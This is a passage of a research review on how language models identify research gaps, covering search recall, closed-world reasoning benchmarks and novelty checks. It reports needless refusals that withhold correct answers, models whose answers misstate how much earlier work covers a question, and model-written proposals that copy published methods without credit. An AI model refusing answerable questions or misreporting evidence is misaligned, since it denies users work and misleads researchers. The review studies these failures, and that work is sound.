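These experiments produced many needless refusals. The two-answer check withheld correct answers on 3% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 13% (Grok 4) of all questions. The models in Munin also abstained on about a third of questions even when they had the right paper.

How often a model should decline to answer depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini both with its usual caution and with an instruction to guess. Guessing added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so guessing is worthwhile only if an error does less than about a tenth as much harm as a correct answer does good. A wrong suggestion for a search term might meet that condition, but an invented finding in a literature review almost certainly doesn't.

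The benefit of the two-answer check is less clear. With Gemini 3 Pro, it withheld about ten correct answers for every 19 wrong ones, so it helps overall only if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. For GPT-5, the threshold is about a quarter.

Many needless refusals also come from poor searching, and a developer can improve the search without encouraging the model to guess. Munin's Qwen models, for instance, refused far less often when they could read papers in several steps and search the web.

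A refusal is also more useful if it names what is missing. Jain and Garimella asked whether Hilton would expand its NoMad hotels as quickly as two of its other brands. A method that simply tried to answer produced a yes, using details that were not in the passage it was given. Jain and Garimella's method identified the missing information as the other brands' expansion timelines, which a system could then search for. Similarly, "these papers cover honeybees in an orchard, and none includes bumblebee counts" would help the student more than "I don't know", because it would tell her what to look for next.

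## When does finding nothing show that a research gap exists?

The student can check the claim "None of these papers counts bumblebees" by reading those few papers. "Nobody has studied this" is much harder to check, because it means that no paper anywhere answers the question. A search that finds nothing supports that claim only as far as it covers the literature on the question.

### Two ways to read a missing fact

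Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from a source is false. For example, a passenger who isn't on an airline's list for a flight has no booking. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact may be true or false. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of large collections of facts, gives the example of a collection with 500 songs by Bob Dylan. If someone asks whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, the right answer is "don't know", even if the idea seems absurd, unless the collection contains something that rules it out.

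Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, also use a reading between these two, the local closed-world assumption, which treats a source as complete for only some kinds of facts. In their example, a record shows that a piece of software passed its tests but doesn't mention approval for release. If the record of approvals is complete, the software has not been approved, but if it is incomplete, we can't tell whether the software was approved.

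A journal's complete table of contents for 2024 can show that the journal published no article that year with "bumblebee" in the title, but not that it published nothing about bumblebees, and it is no evidence about other journals. No index contains all of the scientific literature, so an empty search can't prove a research gap, but it can make one likely.

### How much an empty search is worth

Suppose that half of 100 research questions have an answering paper, and that a search finds such a paper 80% of the time. The search comes back empty for 10 of the 50 answered questions and for all 50 unanswered ones. An answering paper therefore exists in 10 of the 60 empty searches, or 17%. In general,

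probability that an answering paper exists after an empty search = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

where p is the probability before the search that an answering paper exists, and r is the chance that the search would find it.

| Probability before the search (p) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 64% | 31% |

Let p be the probability, before searching, that a study of the question exists, and r the probability that the search would find it. With p = 0.5, r has to be about 0.95 before finding nothing brings the probability that a study exists below 5%. If many people would have thought of the question, p is high, and the gap may well be invented even after a good search. Whether traffic noise affects bee visits is probably such a question. Whether colonies get used to the noise over a summer is more specific and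 harder to study, so p is lower.

The value of r depends on both the search and the model's reading of the results. If a search retrieves the answering paper 90% of the time and the model recognises it as an answer 90% of the time, r is 0.81. The formula also assumes that the model never mistakes an irrelevant paper for an answer. That mistake would produce an overlooked gap rather than an invented one.

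Invented gaps are most likely when only one paper, like Brandt's, answers the question. When several papers do, the search has to find only one of them. If it finds each paper with a probability of 0.4, independently of the others, r is 0.4 for one answering paper and 0.78 for three.

Experts also miss existing solutions when they search. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős as open or solved. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and found none. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a screening of 700 "open" conjectures in which AI and human experts found earlier solutions to eight,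 or about 1%. The true share may be higher, because the screening could also have missed solutions. Sawhney and Sellke add that mathematicians have wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that were already solved.

### Estimating the chance that a search would succeed

One way to estimate r, the chance that a search finds a paper that exists, is to run the same kind of search on a subject whose literature somebody has already mapped. Al Kalbani and colleagues did this with their 102 articles on the Spanish plume. Codex found 42 of them without a library login and 82 with one. For a question that a single paper answers, r would therefore be about 0.41 without the login and 0.8 with it. If p, the chance before searching that the paper exists, is 0.5, the chance that it exists after an empty search would be 37% without the login and 16% with it.

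Most of these articles mention the plume only in passing. A paper that answers a research question might be easier to find because it would discuss its subject at length. The five tools found a larger share of the 18 articles that discuss the plume in depth (22% to 67%, or 4 to 12 articles each) than of all 102 articles (7% to 41%), but every tool missed at least a third of the in-depth articles. Recent articles were also easier to find. Together, the tools found 78% of those published since 2020, compared with 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

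Together, the five tools found 57 articles, but they would have found about 78 if each tool's misses had been unrelated to the others'. They may have found somewhat more than 57, because Gemini reported 19 articles without naming them. Still, tools blocked by the same paywalls tend to miss the same papers, so five empty searches are weaker evidence of a research gap than five independent ones would be.

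Search results also depend on the index. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 183 results in Google Scholar and 11 in Web of Science, which covers only titles, abstracts and keywords. Some older articles are online only as scanned images, where a text search can't find the phrase.

In *ScholarQuest*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured search recall across computer science. They listed the relevant papers for each query in advance, partly by automatic means, so the lists may be incomplete and the true recall lower. On 100 queries that researchers had reviewed, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, finding 64.8% of the relevant papers on average. Its recall was 81.7% for queries about a particular task, dataset or experimental setting, but 40.5% for queries that restricted which papers counted as relevant.

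Research gaps often depend on exclusions, as when the student wants studies of bumblebees but not honeybees. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, three search agents had to find papers on remote but not local replication. The agents treated the excluded term as a keyword and found none of the eight relevant papers.

Researchers who write reviews often test a search on papers they already know. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its search found 145 of 146 known studies. But the researchers had chosen their search terms using studies that an earlier search had missed, so they don't treat this as an independent estimate. They also rechecked 50 randomly chosen records that they had initially passed over and found no eligible studies. That result is compatible with up to about 6% of such records being eligible, which could be many studies in a search that returns thousands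 of records.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) instead compares its collection with the reference lists of two earlier surveys. It estimates a recall of 0.95 relative to those lists, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 0.98. If p is 0.5, a recall of 0.88 would leave an 11% chance that an answering paper exists. The earlier surveys may have missed the same papers, which would make the recall estimate too high. Reference lists can also make a search look worse than it is, because, as *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) points out, people also cite foundational papers and software that have little to do with the topic.

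### When the answering paper uses other words

All these tests give an average over known papers, and a paper with unusual vocabulary is less likely to be among them. The student's search might find all of a dozen test papers about "traffic noise" and still have almost no chance of finding Brandt's article on "vibratory disturbance". That chance is the value of r that matters for her question.

*SoK* (2026) describes this problem in a review of research on anti-forensics, the techniques for hiding traces from digital investigators. Small changes in the search terms greatly changed the results. Some researchers never use the term "anti-forensics" and instead write about ways to "prevent detection by forensic analysis". The reviewers found many of the missing papers only by searching for terms from existing classifications of the techniques.

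According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), citations can help find related work because a paper may cite the work it extends or challenges even if the two use different vocabularies. If Brandt cites Okafor and Lind's orchard study, the student could find Brandt's article among the papers citing that study. Pan and colleagues followed citations for the same reason when they collected their relevant papers. Varying the wording of queries may also help. GPT-5.6 Sol tried many short queries, averaging three words, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose queries averaged five words, found only 41.5% of the relevant papers.

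### Mistaking search results for a complete index

A model that reports a gap also has to judge how much its source covers. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) test this in *When Absence Is Evidence* with a benchmark called CROWN-QA. In one example, the model receives a list of paper titles from an invented conference, MLConf 2024, and has to determine whether any paper at the conference has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. None of the listed titles contains the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the correct answer is no. If the same titles are the top 20 results of a keyword search, the correct answer is unknown. If they are the complete index of the main track only, the correct answer is also unknown, because a matching paper could be in another track.

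The main part of the benchmark is 2,500 pairs of examples. The examples in each pair have the same question and facts, and only the description of the source differs, so the correct answer is "no" for one and "unknown" for the other. A model can err by answering "no" when the source doesn't cover the question (over-closure) or "unknown" when it does (under-closure). In a literature search, over-closure produces invented gaps.

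Min and colleagues tested three small models with different instructions. Each cell in the table gives the over-closure rate, then the under-closure rate.

| Instruction | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule for when to answer "no" | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, and reason step by step | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
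| Rule, and answer "unknown" if unsure | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, then review the answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |

Without special instructions, the models wrongly gave a firm "no" (over-closure) in 37% to 76% of the cases where the answer was unknown. The researchers conclude that instructions mostly shift errors from this kind to the opposite kind, under-closure. The shift was clearest for Qwen. When the prompt told it to answer "unknown" if unsure, its over-closure fell by half, but its under-closure more than doubled. The conclusion slightly understates the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, which, together with the rule, reduced both errors for Qwen and Claude compared with no instruction.

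However, that improvement came mainly from pairs that state the sources' coverage outright. Other pairs only imply it, for instance by calling one source a "master index" and the other a "highlights digest". Even with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models answered both members correctly in only 6% to 15% of these pairs, compared with 95% to 100% of the pairs that state the coverage. They nearly always accepted the complete source but treated the partial one as complete too. When Min and colleagues asked the models to describe what the question and the source covered before deciding, they most often first went wrong in describing the source.

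The problem persisted with real titles from language technology conferences. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 always answered "no" correctly when the question included the full index of both conference collections. It correctly answered "unknown" 98% of the time when the question included the full index of only one. But when the question included a selection of titles from both, it answered "unknown" only 28% of the time. A page of search results is also a selection, and it rarely comes with a warning that it is incomplete.

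Min and colleagues did not test any frontier models, so these rates can't be applied to the best systems of late 2026.

### Noticing what a text leaves out

To identify a gap, a model also has to notice that something is missing from the papers it has read. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of this by giving 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asking what was missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. A simple program could solve the task perfectly.

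Fu and colleagues scored the models by F1, which is high only if a model lists most of the missing items and few that are not missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning had the best average, 71.2 out of 100. The researchers also tested three models on finding added lines. These models scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code, but only 30 to 74 on poems and 29 to 36 on code when they had to find missing lines.

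The researchers suggest that this is because a model processes text by attending to particular parts of it, and a gap has no text to attend to. When they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and two weaker models improved by 17 and 22 points. This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where each gap is.

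The models in AbsenceBench are old, but there is evidence that newer ones have similar weaknesses. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of an object from each of 452 pictures. Nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, noticed the absence in 40% to 70% of the edited pictures, while people noticed it in 98%.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied models that check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling a correct note from one with added or altered information, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the prompt did not help much. Listing the facts in the transcript first, then checking the note for each one, worked better. Two versions of this method detected 25% and 37% of the notes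 with omissions, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the complete ones.

The same approach might help with research gaps. The student could list the species, the type of noise and the length of the study, and have the model check each paper against the list. That would be easier than asking the model what is missing from research on noise and bees, although it can only reveal gaps in the papers that the search has found.

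### Why always answering "unknown" also fails

Although no search covers the whole literature, a model that always answers "unknown" gets no CROWN-QA pair right, because one member of every pair comes with a complete source. Qwen always answered "unknown" on the real conference titles when it had the rule but no instruction to reason, so it was right about every incomplete list and wrong about every complete one.

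Belardinelli and colleagues found that some larger models often make this error. Their prompts stated which kinds of facts were complete and which were not, so the models did not have to infer this from the name of a source. Under the local closed-world assumption, DeepSeek V4 Pro always correctly answered "unknown" when the relevant kind of fact was incomplete. When it was complete, the correct answer was "false", which the model gave only 62% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect in both cases, so a language model can do this task.

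Ordinary accuracy can hide the problem. In the same benchmark, a program that always treats missing facts as unknown gets 70% of the questions right, because many of the answers don't depend on whether the source is complete. But it fails every scenario in which the right answer does depend on that.

For a research gap, "unknown" is never strictly wrong, but the student can't tell from it whether the search took five minutes or was a systematic review. A more useful answer would include the catalogues, dates and search terms, the fact that no answering paper turned up, and an estimate of how likely such a search is to miss one. If p is 0.5, improving r from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the risk that her year of work repeats an existing study from 33% to 17%, which could easily justify another week of searching.

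## How accurately do models report research gaps?

A model can look for research gaps by collecting those that authors mention in their papers or by judging whether any paper answers a given question. Good models find most of the gaps that authors mention, but later work may already have filled them. When asked about an open question, the leading models of 2026 usually recognise that it is open, but their ordinary answers often make it sound partly studied. They tend to call an answered question open when the paper that answers it is missing from both their search results and their memory.

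### Collecting the gaps that authors mention

Salem tested seven models on stated research gaps and on implicit ones, which a reader has to infer from several statements together. For example, a paper might report that a compound improves a biomarker in mice, and also that the biomarker is a poor guide to how human patients fare. The implicit gap is that nobody knows whether the compound helps patients.

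In the easiest test, models had to copy out the sentences that stated research gaps in 286 paragraphs from biodiversity assessments. The paragraphs contained 657 stated gaps. The open model Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of 83 out of 100, GPT-5 scored 79 and GPT-4o scored 56. About 84% of the sentences GPT-4o picked were correct, but it missed more than half of the gaps.

Gaps in papers on COVID-19 were harder to find. GPT-5 found 64% of 973 labelled gaps, Llama 3.3 70B found 42%, and the smallest model found 14%. Salem attributes the difficulty partly to style, because the papers often indicated a gap with a surprising number or an odd result instead of a stock phrase such as "remains unknown". The models missed different gaps, so together they found 80%.

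To test how well models identify implicit gaps, the researchers removed the closing statement about future research from 212 biomedical paragraphs and had the models infer it from the rest. GPT-5 succeeded on 84% of the paragraphs and GPT-4o on 81%, while two small models managed 31% and 23%. The scoring was generous, since a model could offer several gaps and needed only one match. The prompt also included three worked examples. Without them, even GPT-5 produced vague restatements or unsupported speculation.

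These tests measure whether a model can find or predict what authors wrote, not whether the gap exists, which depends on every other paper on the subject. In a small survey, GPT-4o listed the gaps it inferred from about two dozen full articles in 19 fields, and 18 of the articles' authors judged the lists. Of these authors, 83% agreed that the gaps were factually true. But only 56% of responses expressed full agreement that the questions were still open, and another 26% expressed partial agreement.

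### Stated gaps go out of date

A research gap described in a paper may not have existed when the paper was written, and may have been filled since. In *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*, Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues (2026) measured how long suggestions for future work stay open. They used a language model to extract 72,070 suggestions from 23,113 papers on language technology. For each suggestion, software collected later papers that cited the source paper or had a similar abstract, and the model judged whether any of them had taken it up.

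A model judged that later papers had taken up about half of the suggestions. Human annotators found that it too often counted neighbouring work as a follow-up, and a correction based on the stricter annotator lowers the estimate to about 37%. Of the suggestions taken up, 63% had a follow-up within two years. If a model copies a suggestion from a two-year-old paper in this field, the chance that somebody has already worked on it is therefore roughly 23% to 31%.

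This rate only approximates how often the model would invent gaps. Boriceanu and colleagues counted partial follow-ups, which may inflate the figure because a paper can take up a question without answering it. They also counted a suggestion as untouched if their search found no candidate paper, which happened for 16% of suggestions and may lower the figure. The two annotators agreed only fairly well (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement). Language technology also moves quickly, so gaps may last longer in ecology.

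Other researchers wrote 93% of the follow-ups, so checking only the original authors' later work would miss most of them. Suppose that Okafor and Lind ended their orchard study by noting that nobody had tested bumblebees, and that Brandt's article testing them appeared a year later. A model that repeated the remark after that would invent a gap, even though it quoted a real paper correctly.

Lists of open problems in mathematics also go out of date. *From Solvers to Research* describes a screening of 700 conjectures labelled "open". Eight already had solutions, and AI produced apparently new solutions to five others, so the label on those five became outdated during the screening.

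### Correct judgments, unclear answers

Testing whether a model can tell if a particular question is open requires questions that are known to be open. Zyskind tested six frontier systems on 40 such questions, taken from the highest-rated papers at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. Reviewers had accepted the papers as new, and none had a public version before July 2026, so they appeared after the systems were trained. The systems could search for papers available before the submission deadline, but could not retrieve the paper that answered the question.

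Each system received two requests in separate sessions. In the first, a user about to start a project asked whether anyone had already studied the question. In the second, the system received the papers it had retrieved for the first answer and had to reply yes or no, with a probability.

Two AI models then sorted the ordinary answers into "studied", "open" and "hedged". An answer counted as hedged if it called the question partly studied, called it open but described related work as covering most of it, or left the matter unclear. The table shows how often each system recognised that the question was open and how often it stated this plainly in its ordinary answer. For the last column, every system received the papers that GPT-6 Astra had found.

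| System | Judged unstudied | Stated plainly, own search | Stated plainly, shared papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 38% |

Astra judged 39 of the 40 questions to be unstudied but said so plainly in only three of its ordinary answers. These two rates differed by at least 30 percentage points for every system. Nearly all the other answers hedged rather than calling the question fully studied. The share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question unstudied rose from 8% to 30% when it was given the same papers instead of having to search for them.

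When a published paper answered the question and the system had that paper, 88% to 100% of ordinary answers stated plainly that someone had studied the question.

Hedging would be reasonable if earlier papers had covered most of a question, so Zyskind checked how much of each question the cited papers covered. He divided each question into core parts, such as the setting, the method, the outcome and the study design. He counted a near-match claim when an answer described a paper as covering all of these parts or all but one. On the 40 conference questions, three of the systems made 43 such claims, and 34 were wrong because the paper differed in several parts or was even less relevant.

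When the systems checked the same papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. They can apparently read the papers correctly but still exaggerate the overlap when they write advice. Astra, one of the systems under test, also decided which claims were wrong, which weakens this result. But the other two systems still rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims.

The practical harm is harder to judge. Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and decide whether to pursue the project. When an answer did not plainly call the question open, the models recommended 84% of the time that the researcher explain how the project differs from earlier work, compared with 23% when it did. They recommended dropping the project after only one of 240 answers. An anxious doctoral student might react more strongly than a model does, but nobody has tested this on people.

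### The effect of the closest paper

Zyskind built a second set of open questions by altering questions that published papers had answered. He changed one or two core parts of a question or moved it to a distant field, and kept the new version only if searches found no paper that answered it. In the bumblebee example, Okafor and Lind asked whether traffic noise reduces honeybee visits to apple blossom. Replacing honeybees with an unstudied insect would change one part. Asking whether that insect's colonies get used to the noise, instead of whether it makes fewer visits, would change a second part, the outcome.

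When one part of a question was changed, the systems' claims that a paper was a near match were mostly right. After larger changes, these claims were mostly wrong, and 109 of the 138 wrong claims were about the paper on which the original question was based. When a paper differed from the question in several parts, the systems called it a near match 48% of the time if it was that source paper and 6% of the time if it was another paper.

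To test whether the source paper causes the hedging, Zyskind gave each system four papers and then replaced only the source paper with another on the same general topic. The share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. For Astra it fell from 70% to 18%, but Astra classified only 5% of the questions as already studied in both cases, so the source paper changed how Astra wrote about the questions and not how it classified them.

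Hedging changed much less in the three Anthropic systems, and Opus hedged slightly more often after the replacement. The missing paper may still have been in their parametric memory, since taking a paper off the reading list does not remove it from the model. Across all six systems, the replacement reduced hedging by 47 points when the source paper was not in the system's memory, but by only 14 points when it was.

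Models are also more likely to imply that an unstudied question has been studied when the question is plausible. Zyskind combined real terms into unstudied questions and sorted them into nonsensical, far-fetched and plausible ones by how often the terms occur together in published papers. Answers implied that earlier work had covered some or all of the question for 1% of the nonsensical questions, 7% of the far-fetched ones and 19% of the plausible ones, which are the kind a researcher is most likely to ask.

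The problem persists in more capable models. Zyskind gave 22 models identical papers and compared their results with their scores on a public capability index. More capable models judged more accurately whether a question was open (correlation 0.65), but their ordinary answers also differed more from those judgments (correlation 0.81).

Part of the second correlation is arithmetic, since a weak model that wrongly judges that open questions have been studied has fewer correct judgments to state unclearly. But stronger models did write less clearly about open questions, as the share of answers to the conference questions that plainly called the question open fell as capability rose (correlation −0.75). Among the 16 current models alone, the link between capability and the gap was weaker and much less certain (0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.89). Better memory does not explain the link,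 which hardly changed when Zyskind accounted for how many source papers each model remembered.

### Building the answer from the judgment

Asking for the judgment first helped only a little, raising the share of plain answers across the six systems from 52% to 63%. The opening usually matched the separate judgment, but the description of earlier work that followed still made the question sound partly answered.

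Zyskind therefore assembled the answer with a fixed template. The template gives the system's separate judgment, explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered based on the system's own check of that paper, and lists the other papers as related work. Astra's share of plain answers to the conference questions rose from 8% to 95%. When all six systems had the same papers, the share rose from 52% to 92%.

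These gains are partly automatic, because the template repeats a judgment that was usually correct. It also repeats wrong judgments, which is why Opus and Fable reached only 85% and 82%. In a fairer test, with a mix of 30 studied and 30 open questions, the template raised the share of answers that plainly gave the correct status from 47% to 88% for Astra and from 68% to 95% for Sonnet.

The wording of the request matters almost as much. When Zyskind asked which published studies had addressed the question and what they had found, Astra's share of plain answers on the 30 open questions rose from 3% to 80%, and Sonnet's rose from 47% to 90%. Asking directly whether the question was novel gave the worst results. Anyone can use the better wording without building a template.

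With clearer answers, one pair of AI reader models recommended explaining the project's contribution about as often as before (49%, down from 52%), while another pair recommended this much less often (39%, down from 70%).

### When the answering paper is missing

In the tests so far, either the question was open or the system had the paper that answered it. But searches often miss papers, and Zyskind's more detailed results include a test in which the answering paper was missing. He gave Astra and Sonnet 40 questions each that published papers had answered, and with each question he supplied four other papers on the same topic. In a separate session without any papers, he tested whether each system remembered the answering paper by asking it to name the work that answered the question.

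| System | Answering paper | Questions | Judged studied | Ordinary answer: studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Supplied | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Missing but remembered | 26 | 92% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Missing and not remembered | 14 | 21% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Supplied | 40 | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Missing but remembered | 28 | 68% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Missing and not remembered | 12 | 25% | 17% |

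When the models neither received nor recalled the paper that answered a question, Astra judged only 3 of 14 questions (21%) to be studied, and Sonnet only 3 of 12 (25%). They judged the rest to be open even though they had been answered, so these were invented gaps. With so few questions, the true rates could be anywhere from about 5% to more than 50%, but the drop from 98% or more is far too large to be chance.

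The systems also probably could not have done better with a yes-or-no reply. They had four papers on the topic, none of which answered the question, and an unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that no paper does. "Unknown" would have been the right answer, but the request did not offer it. A system could still express doubt through its probability.

Whether models more often invent gaps or miss real ones depends on how good the search is, how well known the answering papers are, and how the user asks. These results don't support the common belief that models mainly invent gaps. The table applies Astra's rates to 100 hypothetical questions, of which 50 have an answering paper and 50 are open. It assumes that Astra always recognises an answering paper that its search finds. In the last row, the search is poor and Astra remembers none of the papers that the search misses.

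| Situation | Invented gaps | Open questions not plainly reported as open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, search finds 80% of answering papers | about 4 | about 46 |
| Yes-or-no judgments, same search | about 3 | about 1 |
| Yes-or-no judgments, search finds 40%, no help from memory | about 24 | about 1 |

The figure of 46 somewhat overstates how many gaps were overlooked, because some of the hedged answers merely leave the matter unclear. Even so, overlooked gaps are the main risk for ordinary questions in well-indexed fields, while invented gaps are the greater risk in obscure fields with many paywalls.

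Most of Zyskind's questions concern machine learning, where many papers are free online and similar work exists for almost any idea. Astra recalled 26 of the 40 missing papers in the test above. It would be less likely to recall a specialist article such as Brandt's, so the bumblebee student's situation is closer to the last row than a computer scientist's would be.

The rebuilt answer could also make invented gaps more common. With the answering paper missing, Sonnet plainly reported 15% of the 40 studied questions as open in its ordinary answers, but classed 45% as unstudied in its separate judgments. A template that opens with the judgment would turn many of Sonnet's cautious answers into confident reports of invented gaps. For Astra, the share of studied questions plainly reported as open would fall from 42% to about 32%. The template is therefore safest after a thorough search.

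### Gaps in a literature of 102 articles

The Spanish plume test avoids the problem of missed papers, at least for articles published up to 2023, because Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM all 102 articles. They asked each tool to name the remaining research gaps as one of ten topics in a longer review. Two severe-storm specialists scored the answers without knowing which tool had written them.

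NotebookLM listed four gaps, such as the poor understanding of storms that start overnight. It attributed all four to the articles and added none of its own. The work on future-work statements shows that such gaps may have closed since the articles appeared.

Codex presented eight gaps as its own inferences from comparing the articles. For example, it proposed tracing the origin of the air across many plume events and studying events that produced no storms. Claude Code separated the gaps that authors stated from those it inferred, and was the only tool to explain where each gap came from. One of its inferred gaps was the lack of a test for whether a weather event counts as a Spanish plume.

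Several of the gaps that Codex and Claude Code reported resemble the recommendations in the published human review, which the tools did not receive. This suggests that a model can infer sensible gaps from a complete set of papers. But the review appeared more than a year before the test, so the underlying models may have seen it in training.

One reviewer noted that all three tools included gaps broader than the Spanish plume, such as better computer modelling of small-scale cloud processes. Such gaps may be real, but these 102 articles are poor evidence for them, because the human review selected the articles for mentioning the plume. Researchers who work on cloud modelling may have filled the gap in papers that never use the term. Checking this would require a search of the literature on clouds.

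Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found the opposite problem in computer science. The models wrote research questions from the papers that had influenced a published study, and experts considered many of the questions too narrow or too closely tied to a single source. The amount of material may explain the difference, since a model given a few papers can focus on their details, while one given 102 articles is more likely to produce general themes.

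The Spanish plume result rests on one answer from each tool, and the two reviewers disagreed about the answers' quality. One, the human review's lead author, rated Claude Code's answer highest, while the other rated all three about equally.

### Looking for evidence against a gap

A system can also test its proposed gaps before it reports them. *SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) describes one that runs on a small open model with 9 billion parameters. For each of five machine-learning topics, it starts with 250 papers and extracts statements such as "method A assumes B" or "method A fails under C", each with the supporting text. It links these statements in a network, which a program searches for patterns that may indicate a gap. For example, several methods may fail under the same condition, or several papers may mention a limitation that none of them addresses.

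Later checks eliminate most patterns. The model first discards candidates that look trivial or already solved. It then reviews some of the remaining ones in five roles. One role collects support for the gap, and another, the sceptic, looks for counterevidence or existing solutions. Two others consider whether the problem is feasible to study and whether the gap has a plausible explanation. The fifth, a critic, gives a final assessment. A fixed rule combines the results into a decision.

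| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Patterns in the network | 836 |
| Candidates after the first screen | 105 |
| Candidates sent for review | 64 |
| Gaps that passed the review | 39 |
| Final groups of research problems | 15 |

Strict filtering should reduce invented gaps, but the size of the reduction can't be calculated from these numbers because Gharat and Komiyama did not measure how many of the 39 accepted gaps, or of the rejected candidates, were really open. The sceptic could also reject real gaps if it mistakes a closely related paper for a solution, as the systems in Zyskind's study often did in their ordinary answers.

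The sceptic's objections do not always stop a candidate gap from passing either. In a separate run on 150 papers, one candidate concerned models that predict what proteins do without using the known hierarchy of protein functions. The sceptic and the critic both pointed out that scoring methods using this hierarchy already exist. The candidate still passed, with a score of 0.664 against a threshold of 0.6.

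The main limitation is that the sceptic searches only the papers the system has collected, so it can't find an answer in any other paper. For one of the five topics, the system obtained usable text from only 137 of the 250 papers. Gharat and Komiyama therefore don't claim that the resulting problems are new to the wider literature. A sceptic that searched several catalogues using different terms would guard better against invented gaps.

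Five AI judges gave the final research problems an average of 6.0 out of 10. A competing system, AI-Scientist-v2, scored 4.6 with the same small model and 5.8 with Claude Opus. The judges scored only how well each problem was formulated and were told not to check whether it was new. Experts would need to confirm even a novelty score from such judges. Sinhahajari and colleagues found that AI judges preferred research questions written by models, while human experts preferred the questions that real authors had pursued.

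## Are the methods that models propose new, and can novelty checks tell?

The model presented Tanaka's method, with buried loudspeakers and cameras, to the bumblebee student as new. Real models also present published methods as their own. Developers of systems that automate research try to catch such proposals with novelty checks, but many checks either miss most copies or reject a large share of original ideas. A recent tool does much better when it is given the copied paper, but its test did not require it to find that paper.

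### Experts who looked for copying

In earlier studies, experts rated how novel and feasible a model's ideas seemed. An expert who doesn't know where an idea came from may well rate it as novel. Gupta and Pruthi therefore asked 13 experts to examine 50 research documents written by models and look for existing papers with similar methods.

Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) contained a method that matched published work step by step or borrowed heavily from it, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed the overlap. Including cases without such confirmation, the total is 18 (36%). With so few documents, the confirmed share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. The documents did not credit the earlier papers, and automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the copied ideas.

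The experts may have counted too many documents as copied, or too few. People who expect copying may see it in a loose resemblance, and authors are not neutral judges of whether somebody has copied them. But experts can only report sources they know or manage to find, so they probably missed some copied methods.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as copying. Some, including Byeongjun Park, described model-written manuscripts that closely resembled their own methods, but not closely enough to count as plagiarism. The team behind AI Scientist, a system that automates research, replied that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions that are common among human authors. To settle that point, experts would have to search just as hard for the origins of proposals written by people. The rating scale adds to the disagreement because its second-highest grade covers methods that mix parts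 of two or three earlier papers. Many good human papers do this too, but they normally cite those papers.

The models in this study date from 2024, so the 24% can't be applied to current ones. There is some evidence that a newer model can propose new ideas. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, which argues for judging each claim in a proposal separately, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 3,000 proposals based on 30 papers from a 2025 conference. Another model then compared each proposal with the eight most similar earlier papers and the eight most similar papers published after March 2026, which Sonnet 4.6 could not have seen in training. For 407 proposals (14%), at least one contribution appeared in the later papers and none appeared in the earlier ones. Some of these ideas may still have been old, because the comparison covered only eight earlier papers per proposal. The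 count can also miss new ideas that nobody has pursued yet.

### Search, compare, decide

A typical novelty check searches a catalogue for related papers, has a language model compare the proposal with their titles and abstracts, and decides whether any is too similar. AI Scientist repeats the first two steps, writing new queries for the Semantic Scholar catalogue until it decides whether the idea is new. Some systems discard a rejected idea and generate another, while others only attach a score or comment to it.

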